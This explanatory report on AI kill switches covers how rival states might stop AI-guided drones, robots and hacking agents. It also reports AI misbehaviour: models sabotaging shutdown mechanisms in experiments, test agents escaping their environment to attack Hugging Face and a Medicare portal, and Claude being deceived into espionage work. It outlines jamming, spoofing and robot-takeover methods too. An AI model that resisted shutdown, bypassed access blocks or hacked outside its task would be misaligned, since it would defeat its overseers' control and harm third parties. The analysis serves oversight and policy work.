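# Kill switches for AI systems between rival states and in military use

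## What a kill switch is and who can hold it

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any means of quickly stopping or restricting the system, from blocking one user's account to cutting the power to a building. Refineries and chemical plants have long used safety systems that halt a process when sensors detect a hazardous condition. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same idea to AI. It describes a kill switch as a mechanism that rapidly interrupts a system or restricts the activities contributing to a harmful incident.

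Most of the public debate concerns a government and the companies under its own laws. During 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills that would make developers keep a shutdown capability, and California's governor ordered work on one. Rival states pose a harder problem. A state would like to be able to stop a rival's AI-guided weapon or AI hacking operation, while the rival would like to make sure that nobody can. It is unclear whether one state can stop another's AI at all, or whether any government would let a rival hold such a control. It is also unclear what a country gains from being able to shut down its own systems while its rivals keep theirs running.

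### What there is to stop

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as "the parameters that encode a system's core intelligence". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so who can shut it off depends largely on where the copies are. A developer that keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet can cut off a customer. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", it cannot recall them. A model inside a robot or drone falls between these two cases. Mondaq's legal explainer, *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a switch in a local device requires remote access to the device and an owner who has not tampered with it.

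An AI model only produces output. If a user asks it to send an email, it outputs a request, which a program with access to the mail account must then carry out. An AI agent combines a model with a program that connects it to tools such as browsers and file systems, so that it can carry out long tasks with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as closing an account will stop it, whatever the model produces.

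An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Its designers have to expect an enemy to attack its communications, so they give it a lost-link behaviour, which is what an uncrewed system does when it loses contact with its operator. It might fly home, circle, or carry on with the mission.

### Six levels, and a narrow and a broad action at each

No single switch can turn off a powerful AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that such a system runs across many computers, so companies are building several layers of defence. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the possible interventions by level and note that each level offers both targeted and blunt actions. Six levels matter most for systems that a state might want to stop.

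| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual holder | Examples from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Refuse an operating licence to every chip of a design | Data-centre operator, chip maker or regulator | Feldgoise and colleagues; Axios |
| Data centre | Turn off one server | Disconnect the whole site | Data-centre owner, cloud company or electricity utility | Axios; Feldgoise and colleagues |
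| Network | Block one internet address for a time | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operator | Feldgoise and colleagues |
| Model | Divert requests on a dangerous subject to a weaker model | Withdraw the model from everyone | Developer | Perez |
| User account | Halt one request or session | Halt a whole company's account | Service provider | Axios |
| Physical machine | Order one drone to land | Ground every drone of that type | Operator, or a maker with remote access | Illustration |

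An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip designed to require one stops working without it. Such licences are still a proposal. Other measures restrict what chips can do without shutting them down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could apply. These limits would hamper very large computing jobs without affecting small ones.

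Stopping an AI system at one level tends to leave something running at another. Perez notes that if the developer halts the model, other systems may still carry out the instructions it has already issued. If a cloud company shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, somebody can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. Stopping the system at any level does not recall messages it has sent or reverse payments it has made.

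Stopping a system can also do damage. Abruptly cutting power to a chemical plant may cause the explosion the shutdown was meant to prevent, so the law requires trained people to shut these plants down in a set order. Cutting power to an armed drone over a town could likewise cause the harm that stopping it was meant to prevent.

### Means, holder, authority and proof

The term "kill switch" covers four things that can exist separately: the technical means of stopping a system, the holder, the legal authority to order a stop, and the ability to check that the stop worked. The holder is the person, company or state that can make the switch work, whether or not it owns the system.

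In June 2026, three days after the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The government claimed the authority to do this, citing national security, though Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Anthropic held the switch but lacked the technical means to cut off only foreign nationals, because it could not sort its users by nationality. It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, and had restored access by 1 July.

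Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap depended on the kind of system. For deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, it was mostly legal, because somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. The 80% is a poor guide to how often kill switches work in general, since two language models classified the incidents and a database of harms tends to leave out stops that came early enough to prevent any harm. The split between legal and technical gaps is more useful. Military robots and hacking agents fall on the technical side, where new legal powers alone would achieve least.

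Proof gets the least attention of the four. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to notify one another and the authorities when something goes wrong, but according to Perez it doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that the California governor's order goes further, calling for independent and continuing checks that a shutdown mechanism works. Between rival states, checking that the other side has done what it promised is called verification. An inspector can visit a data centre at home but needs the rival's permission to enter one on its territory.

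### Four relations between holder and operator

A state may stop its own AI systems. Inside its borders it relies on a domestic shutdown power, which is a government's legal power to order AI systems under its jurisdiction to be stopped, and in its armed forces it relies on command. On 28 July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had to stop agents it was testing. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. Conditions were about as favourable as they get, since the institute owned the research systems, had staff watching them and wanted the agents stopped. Even so, that hour does not include the time before the discovery.

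Supplier-held control is the power of a maker, or of the maker's government, to stop a system after someone else has begun to use it. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, warned that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral American shutdown if chips carried such controls. The June 2026 order caused such a shutdown without any special chip. Britain lost access to both models without warning, according to Mondaq. The same order was thus both a domestic shutdown, as seen from Washington, and a supplier cutting off a customer, as seen from London.

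A rival may stop a system with or without its operator's consent. An agreed switch is a shutdown arrangement that two or more states accept. It would give a potential enemy a control that the operator has consented to in advance. Disabling by force means stopping a system against its operator's will, by jamming, intrusion or physical attack. The technical act may be identical regardless of who performs it or whether the operator consents. For example, blocking a satellite link is routine maintenance when the owner does it but may be an act of war when a rival does.

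### Five conditions, and how they multiply

To stop a system, a holder has to find it, reach it, make the stop take effect, prevent a restart, and be willing to act.

An AI system has to be found before it can be shut down, and finding it can take days. In July 2026, agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can evidently block an attack without finding the system behind it, but it cannot shut that system down.

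Using a kill switch requires a working way to reach it. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials find out who owns the mechanism and how to contact them before issuing an order. An owner in a rival's military is unlikely to respond.

Stopping an AI system often requires action at several levels at once. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to stop an agent's own processes and also cut its network access and its links to the servers running its model. The system may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those scenarios were artificial, and a benchmark built from realistic, benign ones found the behaviour in about 16% of cases. The results therefore show that resistance can happen,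 but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

An agent that has been stopped may also restart. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, argues that only shutting down the internet would guarantee a stop, because an agent's program may need only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit on several computers and can switch from one company's model to another's. Perez claims that conventional measures will stop the program, but the two seem to have different cases in mind. Closing an account works if somebody knows which account the agent is using, while Nguyen is worried about a program that nobody has located.

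The last condition is that the people holding the switch must be willing to use it. Perez reports that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to do so every time. To counter this kind of reluctance, OpenAI now requires its responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole stop works is then

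0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so the steps don't need to be independent for the figures to be multiplied. To get 90% overall, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. A single weak step can bring the overall chance below half, since four steps at 99% and one at 50% give 48%.

Perez recommends redundant ways of stopping a system, which help, but less than fully independent ones would. If two switches each had a 59% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%. But both depend on the same search and on the same person's willingness to act. If only the three steps between those two get an independent second chance, the overall chance of success is about 75%.

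### One drone fleet under each relation

In a hypothetical example, State A flies 200 armed drones made by a company in State B, and State C is A's rival. Each drone carries its own copy of the AI model, connects to A's commanders by satellite, and needs a new software permission from the maker every 30 days.

When A stops its own fleet, most of the conditions are easy to meet. A knows where the drones are, sends a recall order and counts them as they land. The stop is less certain if some drones are out of contact when A sends the order, or if a commander does not want to leave the airspace to C.

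B's government can order the maker to withhold the next permission. It doesn't have to know where the drones are, which removes the hardest step. But the order doesn't ground every drone immediately. A drone that renewed yesterday can fly for another 29 days, and A's engineers will spend those days trying to remove the check.

With an agreed switch, A fits every drone with a receiver that stops the drone when it gets a code held by C. The fleet is then easy to reach, and the difficulty is getting each side to trust the other. C needs to know that the receivers work and that A has not hidden another 50 drones without them. A needs to know that C will not send the code in the first hour of a war, and that no third party can steal it.

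If C has to use force, it may start by jamming the satellite link. The effect depends on the lost-link behaviour that A chose. The drones may fly home, which stops them only until A launches them again, or they may continue their mission. C could attack the airfield instead, if it knows which airfield and accepts the risk of retaliation. In either case, C can't check the result by counting drones as they land, and a drone that has gone silent may have crashed or may be flying on without its radio.

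## Disabling another state's robots and autonomous weapons

To disable a rival's robot without the operator's cooperation, a state has to attack the robot or something it depends on. It can jam the radio link, falsify the satellite signals the robot navigates by, take over the control channel, disrupt the electronics with a burst of microwaves, or destroy the machine. Almost all the combat evidence comes from Ukraine, whose forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

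### Jamming and false navigation signals

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency on which a drone receives its commands. It doesn't have to break any encryption. It only has to reach the drone's receiver with more power than the operator's signal does. In open air, radio power falls roughly with the square of distance, so for two transmitters with similar antennas

noise ÷ signal ≈ (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

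Suppose a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from a jammer that transmits at the same power. The jammer's noise then reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the operator's commands.

A jammer near the target therefore works best in the last moments of an attack. In HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. In The EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, a Russian anti-drone commander says that a pilot who launches from low ground towards high ground will also lose contact unless somebody flies a relay overhead.

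A 2023 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, found about one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front, according to the British military broadcaster Forces News. The crews tended not to coordinate their jamming, which suggests that they also disrupted radios on their own side.

Jamming also stops the operator from using their own kill switch. If the drone is programmed to continue its mission when it loses its link, nobody can call it off.

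Satellite navigation is easier to attack than a control link, because the signals come from about 20,000 km away and are very faint when they arrive. A modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out. It can also imitate them, which is called spoofing, so that the receiver calculates a false position and the drone steers by it. Spoofing does not affect a machine that navigates by other means, and the false signals reach every other receiver in range, including those in civilian aircraft. A misdirected drone also still carries its warhead, so spoofing that protects the intended target can endanger whatever is where the drone comes down.

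### What jamming has achieved in Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that the share of Russian Shahed-type drones "lost" to electronic warfare alone had risen to 45% over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. Shaheds are long-range attack drones, and the basic type flies to preset coordinates without a pilot. The figure is therefore mainly evidence about interference with navigation, and weaker evidence about interference with the control links of piloted drones. Nobody recovers every missing drone, so the figure also depends on inferences about why they disappeared.

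GMLRS is an American-made guided rocket that steers by satellite signals and internal motion sensors. It isn't a robot in the usual sense, but its record shows how a defence can improve over several years. Ukraine's armed forces told RUSI that the share of these rockets hitting their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025, as Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports. Electronic warfare played a significant part, but Russian air defences also got better at interception, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

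Other figures are weaker evidence about jamming than they seem. RUSI's 2023 study put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and named jamming as a leading cause, but we can't work out a loss rate without knowing how many drones flew. The Russian commander quoted by The EurAsian Times claimed that only 10 in 100 Ukrainian drones reached their targets, but he had an obvious interest in reporting a high failure rate, and he blamed the terrain as well as jamming. Ukraine's general staff claimed 1,835 Russian drones for 14 August 2026, according to the UK Defence Journal (2026), but that total doesn't show how many were jammed.

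Jamming and spoofing can probably stop a large share of the machines that depend on radio or satellites. That share changes as each side adapts, so a figure from one year is a poor estimate for the next.

### Flying on without the radio link

The simplest way to protect a drone from jamming is to control it through a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin line behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel along the line as light. According to Forces News, this makes the drone immune to radio jamming and harder to detect. The Ukrainian maker Ptashka claims to have fitted a drone with a 50 km spool. The spool adds weight and the line can snag, but the pilot stays in control for the whole flight and can break off the attack at any moment.

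A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian military intelligence found this method in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. The agency's analysts thought Russia had probably adopted it because Ukrainian interference had made satellite navigation unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Zhluktenko says some Ukrainian systems now use this method too.

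A third answer, known as target lock, has a human choose the target and automates the rest of the attack. The pilot marks the target on a screen, and software on the drone then follows the target's image and steers. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test of such a drone, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot locked on to an old car moving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take about 18 seconds at an illustrative speed of 100 km/h.

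Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, which draws on the New York Times, describes the method in combat near the village of Borysivka. A pilot attacked a Russian drone team twice with ordinary drones, and Russian jamming stopped both. A second pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. The crew lost contact during the approach, but the Bumblebee kept correcting its course and hit the target building, while another drone filmed the result. It isn't known whether any soldiers were inside. The order of events is what one would expect if target lock defeats jamming, but this is one episode, and crews are more likely to tell reporters about successes.

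### How much autonomy is documented

Target lock is in use. Journalists have watched it work, a serving analyst says many Ukrainian drones have it, and the Borysivka attack is on film. It is less certain how much it helps. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but gave no data. Bumblebee's maker counted more than 1,000 combat missions, about half a percent of the number of drones Ukraine used in an average month of 2025.

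A drone with target lock doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a human has already selected the target. The best-documented case of software selecting the target is a Russian drone strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where onboard software was to pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way in and killed three civilians.

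The drones had no antennas, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that they flew in a group of about six without emitting radio traffic, which is good evidence that no pilot was steering them by radio. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from photographs that the recovered drones contained one of its small computers. The claim that the software chose the target is less certain because it depends on Ukrainian investigators, who read unencrypted code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack. Ukraine is a party to the war, so independent examination of that code would strengthen the case. Even so, physical wreckage is much better evidence than a maker's description of its own product.

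Evidence that Ukrainian weapons have selected their own targets comes mostly from Ukrainians who took part. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. In 2024, a manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report, describes this as a one-off test. The account of the test relies on the manufacturer's word.

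Experts disagree about how much humans control the drones now in regular service. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto the targets they find. Zhluktenko says that every system now in service keeps meaningful human involvement, above all in choosing the target. Both men might be right, because the Hornet carries a terminal for the Starlink satellite network, and a distant pilot could be using it to confirm targets that the software has found. No published source establishes how often a human does so.

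In October 2025 The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* said full autonomy was well out of reach and likely to stay there, partly because a small drone cannot carry much computing power. Nine months later, the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike used a computer that sells for a few hundred dollars. The article underestimated what a narrowly trained system could do with cheap hardware. Its doubts about reliability were better founded, since the Zaporizhzhia drone missed its target and killed bystanders. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own may develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

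There is less evidence about other machines. In *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026), a Ukrainian soldier says that ground robots can move and detect the enemy by themselves, but that a human still decides whether to open fire. The evidence that swarms can divide targets among themselves under jamming is still mostly statements by companies such as Shield AI about what their software will do.

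### Does jamming reward autonomy?

If jamming stops drones that need a radio link, attackers have a reason to buy drones that don't. Nobody can call those drones off, including the attacker. To illustrate the incentive, suppose that 60 of 100 drones need a radio link and that jamming stops 80% of those. Jamming then stops 48 drones, and the other 52 continue: 12 that need a link and 40 that don't. The next table varies the number that need a link. Its last column assumes that jamming stops 45% of linked drones, a rate taken from the Shahed figure only to give a milder case.

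| Drones needing a radio link, out of 100 | Continue if jamming stops 80% of them | Continue if jamming stops 45% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 55 |
| 80 | 36 | 64 |
| 60 | 52 | 73 |
| 40 | 68 | 82 |
| 20 | 84 | 91 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

If 60 of 100 drones rely on a link, even a perfect jammer would let the other 40 through. A jammer that stopped 90% of the linked drones instead of 80% would stop six more, but the attacker could cancel that gain by converting about seven drones to work without a link.

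The incentive to make drones independent of their link can also be expressed in money. If jamming stops a share p of linked drones, an attacker needs, on average, 1 ÷ (1 − p) of them to get one through. That is five drones if jamming stops 80%, and about 1.8 if it stops 45%. If a linked drone costs $500 and all other losses stay the same, making it independent of the link is worth up to $2,000 at the higher rate and about $400 at the lower one. The type of computer found in Zaporizhzhia starts at $249, according to Tom's Hardware. Software and integration would add to that, but these figures suggest that the conversion can save money even against mediocre jamming.

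Events in Ukraine broadly fit the argument. Shekhovtsov argues in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* that advances in jamming were the main reason both sides developed new drone technology. Semafor reports in *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. It also reports that British defence officials are considering whether humans must always choose the targets.

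The argument's weak point is that a drone can avoid radio jamming without being autonomous, by using a fibre-optic cable. The 40 drones in the illustration that need no radio link could all be fibre-optic, and the arithmetic would be the same, yet a human would control every one of them until the end of its flight. But the cable limits a drone's range. An army that wants to strike 100 miles away can't use a 50 km spool, so jamming gives it a much stronger reason to use autonomous drones than it gives an army fighting over a few kilometres.

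Armies also want autonomy for reasons unrelated to jamming. Drone pilots have become prime targets, as Kramer notes, and a self-guided drone doesn't need a pilot. Ukrainian developers hope that software will make up for a shortage of soldiers, since Russia has roughly three for every Ukrainian one, according to The Kyiv Independent. Azhnyuk argues that a side that waits for human decisions will lose to one whose machines decide in microseconds. Jamming explains the use of target lock and camera navigation well, because both replace something that jamming takes away, but it is a weaker explanation for software that selects targets, because that software also saves people and time.

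### Microwaves and physical destruction

A defender can still attack the hardware of a drone that doesn't rely on a radio link or satellites. A high-power microwave weapon emits a short, intense pulse that induces currents in the drone's wiring, which can reset or burn out its circuits. The pulse works on fibre-optic and autonomous drones as well as radio-controlled ones, and it can hit several at once if they are in the beam.

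The main limitation of microwave weapons is range. At twice the distance, each square centimetre of the target receives a quarter of the power. A microwave weapon has a much shorter range than a jammer of the same power, because it has to deliver enough energy to disturb the circuits themselves, while a jammer only has to overcome a faint signal. Metal shielding weakens the effect, and the pulse may damage other people's unshielded electronics. None of the Ukrainian loss figures lists microwave weapons separately, so the evidence for their effectiveness comes more from physics than from combat.

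Destroying the drone is the most general method, but cost is a problem when the drones are cheap. A Hornet costs under $10,000 to produce, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a defender who fires expensive missiles at Hornets will run out of money or missiles first. Ukraine therefore sends cheap interceptor drones against Shaheds. But a piloted interceptor needs a radio link, and Russia has begun fitting some Shaheds with jammers to break it. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, an American analyst calls the early results mixed. Because jamming can disrupt even a defence that works by collision, defenders as well as attackers have a reason to automate the last stretch of flight.

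Nets can block drones without anyone sending a signal or making a decision. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The city's defenders have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse software trained to recognise the tanks' shape. Unlike a jammer, the sheeting is useful only against a drone that picks its own targets, and it can fail once the other side retrains the software.

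A state can also attack the people who operate the machines. RUSI found that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators and jamming crews, as Forces News reported. Killing a pilot stops the next flight as well as the current one. Such attacks become less effective as more drones guide themselves, because their crews can leave after launching them.

### Taking over a fleet: the Unitree robots

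A takeover is the most promising method for a state that wants a real kill switch over a rival's robots. The intruder sends commands that the machine accepts as genuine, so it can order the machine to halt or land without wrecking it. A takeover requires a flaw in how the machine checks who is giving orders. If every robot of a model shares that flaw, finding it once could let the intruder take over the whole fleet.

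The fullest public evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells four-legged and humanoid robots worldwide. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the short-range wireless connection that owners use to set up their robots. The flaw gave an attacker complete control of two four-legged and two humanoid models, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). As proof, the researchers published a way to make a robot reboot, which is a crude off-switch. They also warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby without human help.

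Commands could also reach a robot from a distance. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the servers are in China and that the robot's update service also receives commands. Researchers haven't shown anyone using this service to stop a robot, and a maker's remote access raises different questions from an intruder's.

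In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published new flaws that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of a G1. Paganini (2026) notes in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds. Laflamme showed one robot attacking another, but he tested only two, in the same room. It is unknown whether an infection would spread through a warehouse full of them, and nobody has publicly demonstrated stopping a whole fleet.

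A manufacturer can disable such a switch, as Unitree partly did in July 2026 when it changed its online service and closed the route to robots belonging to other owners. The remaining flaws had no confirmed fix in the robot's own software when Laflamme published, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). A state that relied on a secret flaw could lose it the same way at any time, and using the flaw once would probably reveal it. A self-spreading attack on a rival's robots might also reach identical robots in hospitals and factories elsewhere.

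*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six platforms and finds that their security varies widely, from Unitree's robots, whose flaws affect whole fleets, to Boston Dynamics' Spot, which is widely treated as a benchmark. Some of the difference may arise because researchers examine Unitree's robots more, as they are cheap and easy to buy. Military machines are harder to obtain and test, so an attacker would know less about them in advance, and outsiders can't tell how many flaws they have.

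## Stopping another state's AI in cyber operations and data centres

A drone has to come close to its target, so the defender has a chance to jam it or shoot it down, but an AI system that breaks into computers can work from another continent. The defender can block the system's traffic, but this protects only one network, and only until the attacker changes route. To stop the system itself, the defender has to act on the computers that run it.

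A hacking agent often runs in two places, with the model on powerful chips and the program that directs it on an ordinary server. A defender may be able to reach only one of them. The table sorts cases by where the model runs, because the model is harder to replace than the program.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How fast | What the attacker can restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service in the defender's country | The provider | Minutes for a known account, days for a whole campaign | The same program, with a new account or another model |
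| Rented or hijacked machines in third countries | The hosting company, the machine's owner or the local authorities | Hours to weeks, if they cooperate | Copies on other machines |
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own computers | The attacker's government, or a rival using force | No dependable time | Everything, from a saved copy |
| Guarded state data centre | The state that owns it, or a rival using force | Months or years to prepare sabotage | Backed-up weights, on surviving or new chips |

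The times are rough estimates, apart from the days needed for a whole campaign, which come from a real case.

### GTG-1002, a campaign on a commercial service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

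The operators had built a program around Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer. The program split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Humans picked the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

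Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and closed accounts as it identified them. It needed no permission from China and no access to the group's computers. Few other ways of stopping a rival state's AI are as easy or as safe. But the ten days began when Anthropic detected the campaign, and it gives no date for the campaign's start, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked undisturbed.

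Closing the accounts cut the group off from Claude, but the group still had its program and its hacking tools, most of which anyone can download. It also had files listing the weaknesses and passwords Claude had found, written so that another operator could resume the work after an interruption. In one break-in, Claude had created a hidden account on the victim's system, which would let the group back in. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams. Only the victims could shut off this access, and Anthropic warned the ones it could identify.

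The group could probably have connected its program to a different model, since it used an open standard for linking models to tools. Whether it did is unknown, because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. The whole account also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. But the company does admit that Claude broke into government agencies, exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

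Account closures have since become routine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. A ban is harder to apply when the attacker uses someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole the key a company's software used to access an AI model, then used the model to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks. Such traffic appears to the provider to come from a paying customer, and blocking it also cuts off that customer.

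The same report shows why blocking an attack at the victim's end may not last. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software, and rewrite the software until they didn't. Each new detection used to gain defenders time, because human programmers had to respond to it. Anthropic could still stop the agents because they ran on Claude, but it could not have done so if the group had used its own model.

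### The Medicare portal, an agent the victim didn't know about

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament. When the website blocked its access to some information, the agent got the server to run commands sent through the public query page. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

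The incident did little damage and was not an attack on Australia by another state. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The incident is more useful for showing how long a government can fail to notice a foreign AI system inside its computers.

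| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency confirms the flaw | 15 September | 5 |

Australia took 88 days to confirm a flaw that an AI agent had found and used in one morning. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs and found the incident. It told the government that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

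Australia could not have switched the agent off at any point, because OpenAI controlled it. By the time an Australian official opened the email, there was nothing left to stop, though the government could repair its own server. The government had not found the intrusion itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, asked investigators to find out why.

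A government review of the incident recommended that companies report such breaches within a fixed time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A deadline could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when even OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach.

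A hostile state would send no email, so its victim could stay unaware for much longer than 88 days. But an attack that shut down hospitals would attract attention within hours. The long delay is most relevant to spying, where the intruder tries to leave everything working.

### Machines in third countries

Attackers already use other people's computers for the supporting parts of an operation. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report kept its malicious software on disposable rented servers and broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. A French-speaking criminal in the same report rented ten cloud servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords. Both still relied on Claude for the skilled work, and Anthropic could cut off their access.

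If an attacker runs an open-weight model on rented servers, no AI company is involved. The hosting company can then shut the model down, but it may not know what its customer is running. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge would take a combination of broader measures and more coordination. If the agent were running on servers in five countries, officials would have to find and persuade five sets of owners or authorities.

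A friendly government might act the same day, but delays can happen even between parties with no reason to obstruct each other. The Medicare email, a correct warning, sat unread for a day and a half. If the host country sides with the attacker, the request may only give the attacker warning to move.

Shutting down hijacked machines can also harm their owners, who are victims of the attack themselves. Switching off a hospital's server stops the copy of the AI system on it, along with whatever the hospital was using the server for. Relying on hijacked machines is difficult for the attacker too, because a large model needs more memory and computing power than most of them have, and every break-in is another chance of discovery.

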